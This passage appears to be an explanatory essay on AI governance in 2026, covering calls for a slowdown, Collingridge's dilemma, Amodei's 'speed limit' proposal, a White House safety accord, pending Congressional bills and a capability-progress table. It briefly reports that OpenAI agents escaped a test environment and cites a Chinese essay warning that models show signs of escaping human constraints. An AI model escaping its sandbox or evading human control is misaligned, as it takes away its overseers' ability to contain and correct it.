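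The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists three of them. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. A week later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public request for tools to slow AI down. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky thought this kind of common knowledge was missing, and people created it themselves through several partial alarms and a signed statement.

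Yudkowsky could answer that the alarm came too late, or that signing a statement is not the same as acting on it. The first answer can't be checked yet. The second is stronger, since most of the signers went back to work on the same machines.

### A distraction

A third complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions about loans or arrests. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, as did several critics of that year's pause letter.

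Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various dangers. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People in every group were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

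These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people have a fixed supply of worry. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read some headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

Some proposals serve both groups. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would help people who study biased decisions as well as people who worry about AI agents escaping. A ban on superintelligence would mainly help the second group, so it would compete with the first group's proposals for a legislature's time.

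### Collingridge's dilemma

Ng and Yudkowsky each describe half of a problem that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, industries and habits have grown up around it, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

A small calculation shows when it makes sense to wait. Suppose that controlling a technology now would cost 10, and that there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Someone who waits until the truth is clear will pay only if the danger is real, so the expected cost is 20% of the later price. Waiting is cheaper as long as the later price is below 50, or five times today's. More generally, with a probability p of danger, waiting is cheaper if

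later cost ÷ cost now < 1/p.

At p = 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, acting later could be up to 20 times as expensive before waiting became the worse choice. This favors waiting with many technologies, since most rules don't become 20 times as expensive. But the calculation assumes that the truth will become clear while control is still possible, and if it doesn't, waiting leads to the catastrophe.

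Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and decisions that they can reverse cheaply, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He called such decisions corrigible, the word that AI researchers now use for machines. The July statement follows his advice quite closely. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down if needed, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Developing these tools would cost little compared with a pause, and would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small.

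### From a statement to an accord

The people who signed the July statement worked for the companies they wanted restrained. One version had 1,171 names, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signers said that because of competition, no company or country wants to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

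In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety required developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Executive orders take effect much faster than laws, but the next president can cancel them just as quickly. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a draft had given the government 90 days to review advanced models, but the final order cut this to 30 after objections from the industry.

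In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but asked whether anyone should trust the industry to regulate itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race.

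For now, the White House has largely left the AI industry to police itself. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

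The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. One purpose of the controls, quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is sensible to check after the escapes of 2026.

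The dates in the companies' promises make them only slightly easier to test. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, show them nothing until the summer, and still meet the deadline. The companies also promised only to "aim" for a board committee to meet by the end of January.

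### A fourteen-day wait

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Amodei rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

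The speed limit is the proposal most relevant to chain reactions. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic had adopted only 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and said this had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

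A waiting period, like the late neutrons in a reactor, leaves k unchanged but lengthens the generation time. Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to build, and the work can't start until the previous generation is available to help. A 14-day wait then makes the cycle about 16% longer, and a 90-day wait doubles it. In practice, researchers would keep working with older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

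The wait matters more if generations get shorter. In the growth model with r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite period. A fixed wait makes this impossible, because 14 days between generations allows at most 26 a year, and 90 days at most four. Twenty-six is still a lot, so a 14-day wait would prevent only the most extreme kind of explosion, and only at companies that observed it. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

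### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have written many AI bills but passed none that would regulate the most advanced models. On 23 July 2026, two Republican representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. The bill includes independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators had plans for a "kill switch", a safety law and a ban on superintelligence, but no votes were scheduled (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*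 (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

The proposals had become much stronger by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
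| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with current backing from both parties, though it has only one Republican supporter. The government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the Act became law, but most of its measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem. A more immediate problem is that the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

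Binding rules exist elsewhere. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. But AI changes so quickly that such rules are hard to write. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it included no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during negotiations.

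In China, the change in late 2026 was mostly in what officials were willing to print. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not binding, but it weakens the argument that American restraint is pointless because Chinese leaders don't take the danger seriously. Amodei also mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

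### How much the machines changed in the meantime

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough way to compare these delays with progress in AI. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year for two years. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. The table shows how far the best score would rise during each delay at about 14 points a year.

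| Step | Kind | Time | Rise in best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research | Promise by one company | 14 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Action by one company | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 |
| July statement to White House accord | Talk, then promise | 9 weeks | 2.4 |
| Accord to its first minimum standards | Promise | 4 months | 5 |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act, once passed | Proposed law | 18 months | 21 |
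| Recombinant DNA, moratorium to funding rules | Condition of funding | 23 months | 27 |
| EU AI Act, in force to fines for general-purpose models | Law | 2 years | 28 |

The best score has therefore risen only a few points between the talk of risk and the promises it prompted, but 20 points or more before laws followed. The delay built into the SAFE AI Act is slightly longer than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The best score would have risen 27 points in the time it took the biologists of the 1970s to get rules, even though they acted faster than almost anyone else facing a possible catastrophe.

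The index measures performance on benchmarks, not danger, and five points may matter a great deal at one level and hardly at all at another. Rules also don't have to change every time the machines do. Drivers still obey speed limits that officials set for much slower cars. Legislators may be slow to deal with AI (Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello), but they have to pass a well-chosen rule only once.

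That favours rules about the rate of progress over rules about particular abilities, because a new model may soon make the latter obsolete. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, would apply to a model of any strength. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know how quickly a company's unreleased models were improving and how much of its research was done by AI. Companies still publish very little of this information.
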